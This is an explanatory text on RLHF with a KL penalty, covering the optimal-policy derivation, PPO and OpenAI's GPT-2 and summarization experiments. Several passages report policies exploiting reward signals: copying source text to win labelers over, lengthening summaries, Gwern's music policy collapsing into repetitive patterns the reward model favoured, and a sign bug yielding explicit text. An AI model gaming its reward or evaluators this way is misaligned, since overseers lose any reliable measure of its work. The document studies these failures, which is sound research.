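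The average is taken over the policy's own outputs, so the penalty depends on what the policy writes. A policy that always wrote one output to which $\rho$ assigned a 25% probability would have a divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats. The divergence would be 3.0 nats if that probability were 5%, and 13.8 if it were one in a million. Dropping bad outputs adds little to the penalty as long as the policy replaces them with text that is also likely under $\rho$.

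The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum over tokens. In the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens. This is about 0.42 nats per token, so the policy made a typical token it wrote about 1.5 times as likely as $\rho$ did.

The reward that the policy actually maximizes combines the score with the penalty:

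$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The average of this quantity over the policy's outputs is the expected score minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the average score must rise to offset each additional nat of divergence. At $\beta=0.1$, moving one nat further from $\rho$ improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.1.

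Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for keeping its outputs varied. It keeps those outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, which guards against overoptimization, in which scores keep rising while people like the outputs less. In the style tasks, it also helps define the task, because labelers judged only style.

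The penalty splits into $-\beta\log\pi$, an entropy bonus that favors variety, and $+\beta\log\rho$, which favors text that is likely under the starting model $\rho$. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy with only the entropy bonus, its two continuations of the story differed from each other, but both were still gibberish. The English stayed intact only when the penalty also included the $\rho$ term.

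Two training runs with the same $\beta$ can end at quite different distances from $\rho$, because training involves chance, and this makes them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target for the divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho)-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

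The clip function replaces values outside the stated range with the nearest limit. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 15, it is 50% over, but clipping reduces this to 20%, so the controller raises $\beta$ by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ would take 35 such adjustments in a row, so it changes gradually and a noisy measurement has little effect. The summarization runs used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

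### The best possible policy

The penalized reward has an exact solution, which shows what the training is aiming at. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of the proof. For one input, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, it can move inside the logarithm:

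$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them a proper set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

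$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$. This best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score for an input multiplies $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels out, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point does not affect the best policy. Direct preference optimization, a later method, solves the formula for $r$ instead, which lets it train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

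Suppose the starting model can continue the deposit post in only three ways. It adds another sentence to the post with probability 0.70, writes a vague summary with probability 0.25, and writes an accurate summary with probability 0.05. The reward model scores these 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta=1$, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.1, and multiplying the probabilities by them gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.38, gives the best policy's probabilities.

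| Output | Score | Starting model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sentence of the post | 0 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Vague summary | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Accurate summary | 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Average score | | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| KL from the starting model (nats) | | 0 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 2.37 |

At $\beta=1$, the best policy has an average score of 1.55 and a penalty of 0.68, for a net value of 0.87. A policy that always wrote the accurate summary would score 3 but incur a penalty of 3.0 nats, for a net value of almost 0, which is worse than the untrained model's 0.40. The penalty therefore prevents the collapse that maximizing reward alone would produce, but the best policy still writes something other than the best summary more than half the time.

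The formula only reweights what the starting model can already write. An output with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero for any reward. Language models rarely give exactly zero, so the practical question concerns outputs that are very unlikely. The ratio between any two outputs changes as follows:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\rho(y_1\mid x)}{\rho(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

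If the starting model wrote the accurate summary once in a million attempts, the summary would need a score 13.5 higher than that of the most common output to become equally likely at $\beta=1$. The required lead is proportional to $\beta$, so it would be only 1.35 at the value used for news articles and 0.40 at the value used for Reddit posts, where the starting model's scores have a standard deviation of 1. By the formula alone, then, a small $\beta$ lets the policy move very far from the starting model.

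Training imposes the harder limit, because the policy learns only from outputs it samples. An output that appears once in a million attempts at a post will almost certainly not appear in the few attempts the post gets. Training can still reach that output in stages if more common, intermediate outputs also score well. For example, a policy may first learn to mention the deposit and later to describe the dispute correctly. If no intermediate output scores better than the rest, the reward cannot guide the policy toward the rare one. This is one reason to start from a model that already writes passable summaries.

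In the test with the Amazon classifier, Ziegler and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could check how close training came to the optimum. They estimated the best possible policy by sampling many continuations from $\rho$ and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training episodes, their policy scored well below the best possible for its distance from $\rho$, though longer training mostly closed the gap. They could not make the estimate for large distances, because the continuations with the most weight were too rare in samples from $\rho$.

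Any exact wording of a summary is rare, so the formula is more useful when applied to groups of outputs. In the earlier example of the question about summer, the base model answered correctly 20% of the time. Raising this to 90% means raising the odds of a correct answer from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. If all correct answers share one score and all other outputs share a lower one, the gap between the two scores must be $\beta\log 36$, or about 3.6 at $\beta=1$. A reward model that scores correct answers sufficiently higher could thus correct much of the mismatch in form and content without teaching the policy a new fact. This fits OpenAI's description of RLHF as unlocking what GPT-3 could already do, though the formula doesn't rule out that training also builds new skills in small steps.

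### Reward as evidence

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the starting model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. In their derivation, all rewards are zero or negative, and $e^{r}$ is the probability that an output is acceptable. For example, if $r$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the best policy at $\beta=1$ is the starting model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

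Subtracting 3 from each score in the deposit example gives −3, −2 and 0 and does not change the best policy. The three outputs are now acceptable with probabilities of 5%, 14% and 100%. Given only that the starting model wrote something acceptable, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.29 that it was the extra sentence, 0.29 that it was the vague summary, and 0.42 that it was the accurate one, as in the table. Halving $\beta$ squares each output's probability of being acceptable, as if a second, independent judge also had to accept it.

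A program could therefore sample from the best policy without training anything, by drawing outputs from $\rho$ and keeping each one with its probability of being acceptable. In the example, it would keep about 12% of them at $\beta=1$. That share falls quickly as good outputs become rarer, and the program has to repeat the sampling for every user. Reinforcement learning instead trains a network once to approximate the same distribution directly. Korbak and colleagues value separating the target distribution from the training method because it distinguishes two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong because the reward is wrong, or training may fail to reach a good target.

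Korbak and colleagues also argue, more strongly, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without the KL term degrades the text, while generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution without maximizing a reward, gives results comparable to those with the KL term. In their view, RLHF therefore succeeds because it matches a distribution. They defend the use of a full distribution even for a user who needs only the best summary, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because a language model's single most likely output is often poor.

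The mathematical equivalence is exact, but it concerns the objective and gives little information about what training achieves. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on practical choices. They also say it does not yet explain why, as researchers at Anthropic observed, the average reward during training grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. If the starting model's scores are normally distributed, the formula gives exactly this square-root relationship for the best policies at different values of $\beta$, but a policy in the middle of training is not one of them.

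*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but doubts that the explicit penalty matters much in practice. It reports that stopping training at a chosen KL divergence often works about as well, and cites a finding that the penalty let policies gain more of the learned reward, but no more of the true reward, at the same distance from the starting model. This weakens the claim that the penalty term is necessary. It is still compatible with the view that closeness to the starting model is what matters, because early stopping also keeps the policy near $\rho$.

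### Training the policy with PPO

Knowing the formula for the best policy does not give the network's parameters, because computing $Z(x)$ would require listing every possible text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore searched for the best policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO repeatedly samples outputs from the policy, scores them and updates the policy.

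For summarization, each cycle begins with 512 inputs, and the policy generates one summary for each. The reward model assigns one score to each finished summary. A frozen copy of $\rho$ computes probabilities for the same tokens, which are used to calculate a small KL penalty for each token. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the final token received the reward model's score of 4.50, and the earlier tokens received only their KL penalties. The rewards for a summary add up to $R(x,y)$.

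The reward model cannot usefully score a partial summary, because it was trained only on finished ones. Huang and colleagues found that its output at earlier tokens was almost always negative and meaningless as a score. For the same reason, unfinished outputs need a special rule. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that did not reach a line break within the allowed length, which also trained the policy to stop.

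A single score at the end leaves open which tokens deserve the credit. PPO handles this with a value function, a network that predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts 1.0 after "Landlord" and −0.5 once the policy has added "returned", which makes the summary false. If the KL penalty for that token is 0.1, then the token changed the outlook by −0.1 − 0.5 − 1.0 = −1.6. In general, if $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ is the prediction just before it, the change is

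$$\delta_t=R_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

The predictions can be wrong, so the algorithm also takes later changes into account, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per token:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The sum $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the summary turned out because of that token. At $\lambda=1$ it equals the actual remaining reward minus the prediction. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because a good summary can contain several bad words. At $\lambda=0$ it relies entirely on the value function. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$.

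The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Writing outputs is expensive, so Ziegler and colleagues trained on each batch four times before sampling a new one. After the first pass, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and the estimates become less trustworthy the further it moves. PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from one batch. Let $w_t$ be the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. PPO maximizes

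$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(w_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability above 0.12 if the token is good, or lowering it below 0.08 if it is bad, does not increase the objective further. Taking the minimum ensures that this limit applies only to improvements. If an update accidentally lowers a good token's probability to 0.05, the objective still counts the full loss, and training pushes the probability back up.

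Schulman and colleagues compared versions of this objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. A KL penalty between the old and new policies, with a coefficient that adapted during training, averaged at most 0.74. With neither limit, the average was −0.39, largely because one task ended far worse than a random policy. The networks were tiny and controlled simulated robots, so the exact ranking may not carry over to language models, but unlimited updates are a general danger.

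Clipping restrains how much the policy changes from one batch to the next, but not how far it moves over the whole of training. Ten batches that each raised a token's probability by 20% would make it about six times as likely. The KL penalty against $\rho$ measures the distance from the starting model, so it discourages drift even when each step is small. Ouyang and colleagues later added another restraint for InstructGPT, a term that rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well.

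Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy as separate networks, although both start from $\rho$. They had tried several times to use one network with two outputs, but failed. They expected sharing to save computation, and practice at writing might have kept the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. However, they had at most 60,000 labeled comparisons for the reward model and two million episodes for the policy. Keeping a shared network good at both jobs would have taken many passes through the comparisons, and the network would have overfitted, memorizing those comparisons instead of learning what labelers generally prefer. They trained the separate reward model with a single pass.

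Stiennon and colleagues also separated the value function from the policy. If the two share a network, early updates to the value function can damage the language skills the policy learned in pretraining, because the value function's predictions are still poor. They initialized the value function with the reward model's parameters, since both predict a summary's score. Their training thus used four networks of the same size: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value function.

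## The first experiments on GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues got the labels for all four tasks from Scale AI, which distributes labeling work to freelancers. In the first style task, sentiment, labelers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations of a book excerpt. In the second, descriptiveness, they picked the most vivid one, counting only physical details. In the summarization tasks, the policy read up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or a CNN/Daily Mail article and wrote a summary of at most 75 tokens.

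According to the instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it contained information that wasn't in the text. The instructions did not mention copying, which affected the results.

### How reliable the labels were

An early version asked labelers to rate each output from 1 to 10, which can give more information per answer. It worked badly because careful labelers could use the scale differently, careless ones could pass the quality checks with simple strategies if most scores were 7s and 8s, and scores drifted as the policy's outputs changed.

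People still often disagreed when picking the best of four outputs. After the experiments, two of the researchers answered a sample of questions that five labelers had already answered. All the outputs in these questions came from the starting model.

| Who picked the same output | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people picking at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
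| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its table lists those figures as the agreement between labelers. The difference matters for interpreting the summaries. On sentiment, labelers agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other, as one would expect from people who share a goal but make random mistakes. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other more than with the researchers, so they may have shared a standard that the researchers did not. The margins of error are as large as five points, so this evidence is weak.

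Scale's quality control had a weakness too. A few trusted labelers answered a large set of questions. Those on which several of them agreed became hidden tests for the freelancers, and Scale dropped freelancers who did badly. But the tests used outputs from the starting model, and the policy's outputs stopped resembling these as training went on. A freelancer could therefore, in principle, have spotted a test and taken more care over it.

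### A simulated labeler

To test the learning procedure separately from the labelers, Ziegler and colleagues replaced them with a program that always picked the continuation their Amazon review classifier scored highest. The classifier's score was the true reward, so they could compare a policy trained on the program's picks with one trained directly on the score. They ran the experiment on a smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, using five random seeds.

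With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, the policy scored nearly as well as it did with direct access to the reward. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes gave faster progress, which Christiano and colleagues had also seen in their work on games and robots. So the reward model can replace a known reward, at least when the labels are consistent and unaffected by fatigue.

### Results on style

For the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks, Ziegler and colleagues mostly collected comparisons offline, using continuations written by the starting model. They then compared pairs of models on 1,024 book excerpts. Three labelers each picked the best of four continuations, two from each model, and the majority decided which model won.

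A policy trained on 5,000 comparisons beat the starting model on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Quadrupling the data added little, as the policy trained on 20,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for sentiment and 53% for descriptiveness. When the 5,000 comparisons were collected online, the resulting policy beat the offline version 50% and 52% of the time. Performance dropped only with fewer than 5,000 comparisons. The researchers suggest that style needs so little data because pretrained models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few labels.

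This is far fewer answers than the simulated labeler had to give, but the human test was much easier to pass. The policy only had to beat a model that nobody had trained to be cheerful, whereas in the simulated test it had to match a policy trained on the true reward.

The more informative comparison is with a policy trained to maximize the Amazon classifier's score. The policy trained on human choices beat it 77% of the time. In one excerpt, the heroine rises to face a man named Gunnar, and the classifier-trained policy continued with "I love this. I love this whole room," which would suit a hotel review. Labelers wanted a happy story, and a classifier built for product reviews is a poor substitute for their judgment, much as ROUGE is a poor substitute for human judgment of summaries.

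The published samples also show how the trained policy earned labelers' preference. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The starting model continued with dialogue, such as a request to speak to an officer, while all three continuations from the trained policy have the constable smiling. Seven of the trained policy's nine sentiment samples mention a smile, compared with none of the starting model's nine. Adding a smile is an easy way to make almost any scene more positive in 24 tokens, so labelers' choices would reward it, but it is only one narrow way to make a continuation happy.

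Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same pool of labelers who trained it. High win rates then show that the reward model and the policy fitted these labelers, but not that the labelers judged what the researchers cared about. For style, the labelers' judgments are hard to separate from what the researchers cared about, because a continuation is cheerful if readers find it cheerful. But a summary can be wrong about its source, and a busy reader may not notice.

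### Results on summaries

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used online data collection, gathering labels while the policy trained. They retrained the reward model 19 times during this period, each time from a fresh start on all the labels so far. Three quarters of the labels to be collected during policy training were due by its halfway point.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" compared its main RLHF model, trained on 60,000 labels, with several others. One was an SFT model trained on the human-written summaries, of which there were far more than 60,000. Another was trained with SFT and then RLHF. For each pair of models, three labelers compared one summary from each model on 1,024 texts. In the table, ROUGE is the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

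| Source of summaries | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | RLHF model's win rate, Reddit | RLHF model's win rate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF model | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | – |
| Zero-shot GPT-2 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 96% | 91% |
| SFT | 11.9 | 31.1 | 97% | 80% |
| SFT, then RLHF | 12.5 | 31.6 | 80% | 74% |
| Lead-3 | 11.8 | 31.6 | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written references | – | – | 96% | 84% |

The RLHF model scores lower on ROUGE than the SFT model on both datasets, and the model that combined the two methods scores highest. The labelers ranked the models in the opposite order, by wide margins. Böhm and colleagues had found a similar conflict and could reasonably trust the human judgments over ROUGE.

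Oddly, labelers preferred the RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Yet they preferred lead-3, which needs no training, to the RLHF model. They also preferred lead-3 to the human-written summaries, on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

Some of the reference summaries were bad and rightly lost. One Reddit user wrote a long, heartfelt post about a singer and summed it up as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", a small example of the mismatch of content. In another post, a viewer complained that a television series had fallen apart in its last season, and the SFT model summarized it as "10/10 would watch again", which is a common way to end an online review but the opposite of what the viewer thought. But jokes and slips in the references cannot explain why copying the opening beat everything else.

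### The model that learned to copy

The researchers said the RLHF model had become a "smart copier". They measured how many sentences in each model's summaries appeared word for word in the source, and checked 30 summaries per dataset for statements the source did not support. OpenAI published the figures on copied sentences alongside the paper.

| Source of summaries | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
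|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then RLHF | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RLHF model | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human-written references | 1% | 3% | – | – |

Earlier summarizers often had a special component for copying, but this policy had none and learned to copy from the labels. Copying made its summaries more accurate. The other models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences in ways that made them false. Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the gap between 6 and 26 is too large to be due to chance.

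The policy's copying was also selective. On news, 78% of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% did when the article began with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% for posts that opened with "hi", "hello" or similar words. Ziegler and colleagues did not attribute this to the reward model, because the zero-shot model also skipped such openings.

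A summary copied from its source can still mislead. In one published sample, a Reddit user argued that nobody yet knew what had gone wrong with some voting machines, and introduced a made-up illustration with "E.g." The RLHF model's summary took almost every word from the post but left out the user's point. It also dropped the "E.g.", so it reported the illustration's tally of 120 votes on a machine as fact, and it broke off mid-sentence.

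The zero-shot model already copied occasionally, and training made this far more common. By the formula for the best policy, a mild but steady preference for copied text would be enough to cause this, so labelers need not have chosen copied text every time. Suppose, as a simplification, that every summary is either copied or not. At the penalty used for news, the best policy would go from 8% copied to 98% if copied summaries scored only 0.6 standard deviations higher than the others. For Reddit posts, where the penalty was weaker, an advantage of about 0.1 standard deviations would raise copying from 4% to 71%.

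The formula doesn't explain all of the results. Before RLHF, the SFT model copied more news sentences than the zero-shot model, but RLHF raised its share of copied sentences only to 30%. Labelers liked its summaries after RLHF less than those of the model trained with RLHF alone.

### Why labelers chose copied text

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The benign one is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and the zero-shot model was accurate when it happened to copy, so training reinforced copying. On this account, the labelers followed their instructions, and the policy found an uninteresting but valid solution to the task as written.

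This explains the wins over the other models, which were often wrong, but not the wins over the human references, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They concluded that labelers were using a shortcut, which OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it". Freelancers want to work fast, and checking whether a sentence appears in the source takes seconds, whereas checking a paraphrase requires understanding the whole text.

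Later evidence supports the shortcut explanation more for Reddit than for news. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers much more closely, yet these labelers also preferred lead-3 to the news references, and the researchers generally agreed with them when they checked. The same labelers rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts. Preferring the opening sentences of a news article may be the right judgment, because they hold the main facts. The opening of a rambling Reddit post is much less likely to be a good summary, so a 97% preference for its first three sentences over its author's own summary looks like a fault in the labeling.

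In either case, RLHF worked as designed, and the error came from a difference between what labelers picked and what the researchers wanted. A win rate cannot reveal this difference if the same labelers pick the winners. The researchers found it by reading the summaries themselves.

### How much was noise

Models trained on more labels did not always win. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels won 79% of the time against the one trained on 15,000, but only 40% of the time against the one trained on 30,000. On news, it won 62% of the time against the 30,000-label model and 47% of the time against the 15,000-label model.

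The choice of test articles can't explain the 40% win rate, because with 1,024 articles the standard error is only about 1.6 percentage points. The model clearly lost, but a second training run with the same settings could have produced a better or worse one. Ziegler and colleagues did not repeat their runs with human labels because of the expense. They left error bars off their charts of human results because they could not estimate what they considered the largest source of variation.

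The large gaps are probably safe from this problem. Only very unlucky training could turn a 96% win rate into a loss, and the wins over zero-shot GPT-2 appeared in all four tasks. Smaller differences are less secure, including the one between online and offline collection. The online model beat an offline one with the same number of labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table has 64%.) The online model also scored three points higher in average ROUGE on news, though the researchers said this gap might be largely noise. Their evidence for online collection on summaries was one pair of models per dataset and their impression that the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

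### The night the reward changed sign

One training run failed in an unusual way. While reorganizing the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever the reward model scored lowest. On its own, such a mistake would usually produce incoherent text. The same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, however, and the two errors together left the policy anchored to ordinary language. In effect, it maximized

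$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

This is the intended objective with only the first sign changed. Labelers on the sentiment task had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was happy. The policy quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the opening. Its English stayed fluent because the KL penalty still worked.

The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop an assembly line.

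If the sign of an accurate reward model's score is flipped, training pushes the policy toward the worst outputs. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it keeps the text natural but does not control whether it is acceptable.

### What the researchers decided to change

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the disappointing summaries on poor data quality, and much of that on online collection. Labels had to come back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the text. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after the run ended. Even their offline data suffered, because they had expected online collection to be essential and had asked Scale for fast answers throughout.

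The software was also hard to work with because label collection, reward model training and policy training all ran at the same time. A bug in one part broke the whole system, and it was difficult to test any part alone. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed working in batches: collect labels on the starting model's outputs, train a reward model and freeze it, train the policy, then collect labels on the new policy's outputs and repeat. This keeps most of the benefit of judging the policy's current outputs and leaves time to check the labels before training on them.

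The researchers also thought the question they asked labelers was too vague. One summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong. Honest people will weigh these faults differently, and even the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four summaries only about 60% of the time. More labels would average out some of the disagreement, but would not make it easier to tell a careless labeler from one with different priorities. They suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. People who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

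### Attempts by others

OpenAI released its code for the offline version, along with some of the labels and small fine-tuned models. The pseudonymous writer Gwern tried the code on folk music written in ABC, a text notation, and described the attempt in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. He had started with poetry but gave it up because the poems took too long to judge and each was flawed in a different way.

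From November 2019 to January 2020 he went through about 23 rounds of training and rating. He listened to pairs of tunes for more than 40 hours and recorded 7,429 comparisons, counting each tie twice. The policy kept collapsing into repeating a single note or phrase until the end of the piece. Each time, he rated the bad examples and retrained, but after another day or so of training the policy usually found a new repetitive pattern that the reward model scored highly. He had weakened the KL penalty because it seemed to stop the policy from exploring. Strengthening it again delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

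He compared tunes from the final policy with tunes from the ordinary fine-tuned model, without knowing which was which. He preferred the policy's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, which is 44% (he gives it as 46%) and close enough to half that it could be chance. Three months of work had brought no visible improvement, but cleaning up the training data had made an immediate difference.

One obstacle was a rule in the code, left over from the original tasks, that gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a period in the right place. The rule is a sensible way to get complete sentences from a novel, but ABC music rarely contains periods, so every tune scored −1. The policy had nothing to learn from until Gwern found the rule and removed it.

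Gwern mainly suspected that he had too few ratings, since summarization had taken 60,000. He also thought each of his comparisons carried much less information than OpenAI's. OpenAI's labelers chose among four continuations of the same passage, so their choices reflected what the policy had added, whereas he compared pairs of unrelated tunes, which differ in many ways. He likened this to running an experiment on random people when one could have used identical twins. Software had also supplied most of the reward model's training labels by failing tunes that were broken or repetitive, and Gwern worried that the model had learned to spot broken notation instead of good music.

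Any of these, the small model, or the untuned settings could have caused the project to fail, so the failure is weak evidence against the method. It is better evidence about how general the method was in 2019. The equations are not specific to novels or news, but the working system depended on many choices that suited those tasks, and someone with a new task had to find out which ones to change.

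The code does work on the tasks it came with. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues rewrote it in modern software and got learning curves for sentiment and descriptiveness nearly identical to those from OpenAI's version. Part of OpenAI's text data had been lost or corrupted by then, so they substituted similar data. They did not attempt the summarization tasks, where the labels had been the problem.

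## Summarization with better human data

Ziegler and colleagues thought their summarizer copied text mainly because its labels were bad. If they were right, better labels should produce a better summarizer, even with much the same training method. Stiennon and colleagues tried this in 2020. Six of the nine researchers on their team had worked on the earlier GPT-2 experiments.

### Changes to the labeling

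The team collected comparisons in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had proposed, instead of online. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. They eventually released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

They also changed who did the labeling and how. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an overview for general readers, the team paid about 80 contractors by the hour rather than per summary, so labelers gained nothing by rushing. New labelers went through training, asked questions in a shared chat room and had one-on-one video calls with the researchers. The researchers spent a long time reading summaries themselves before writing down what made a good one, and they kept checking whether labelers agreed with them.

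Labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. That set was somewhat favorable, since agreement across all the training data was about 73%.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 2019 ones, because two people picking at random agree half the time on two options and a quarter of the time on four. Rescaling them so that 0 is random picking and 1 is perfect agreement roughly corrects for this. On Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other about equally in both projects, at 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. (The first figure would be 0.28 if the main text of the 2019 paper is right and its table is wrong.) So the task still left about as much room for honest disagreement,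 but the labelers now seemed to be applying the researchers' standard.

The policies were also larger. They used the GPT-3 architecture, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, while the earlier GPT-2 policy had 774 million. Each started from an SFT model trained on Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, and they dropped news articles from training because copying the opening of an article is already a strong baseline.

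### Whether bad labels had caused the copying

Both the SFT models and the RLHF models copied less from the source than the pretrained models did. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by how many of a summary's word pairs also appeared, in order, in the source.

This is weaker evidence about labels than it looks. The 2019 policy that went through SFT before RLHF was trained with the old labels, and it also copied only 6% of its sentences from Reddit posts. Starting from SFT may therefore be enough to prevent wholesale copying, whatever the labelers prefer.

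The labelers' choices are better evidence, because they don't depend on how the policy was trained. The 2020 labelers did not share the 2019 freelancers' preference for summaries that copied the openings of Reddit posts, which fits the shortcut explanation. The team never varied the pay, the training and the contact with researchers separately, so the comparison does not show which of these changes mattered.

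### Results on Reddit posts

For the main test, labelers compared each model's summary with the one the post's author had written.

| Model | Win rate against the author's summary |
|---|---|
| SFT, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| RLHF, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion parameters | about 70% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion parameters, adjusted for length | about 65% |

On summaries of Reddit posts, the smaller RLHF model did much better than an SFT model ten times its size, so changing what the model was trained to do helped more than a tenfold increase in parameters did. But reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model alone took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and the labelers also had to be paid.

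The win rate is adjusted for length because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write nearly as much as the limit allowed. This preference isn't exactly a mistake, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, but it makes the comparison with a shorter summary unfair. The researchers estimated that the win rate would have been about five points lower at equal length, so length explains roughly a quarter of the model's lead over 50%.

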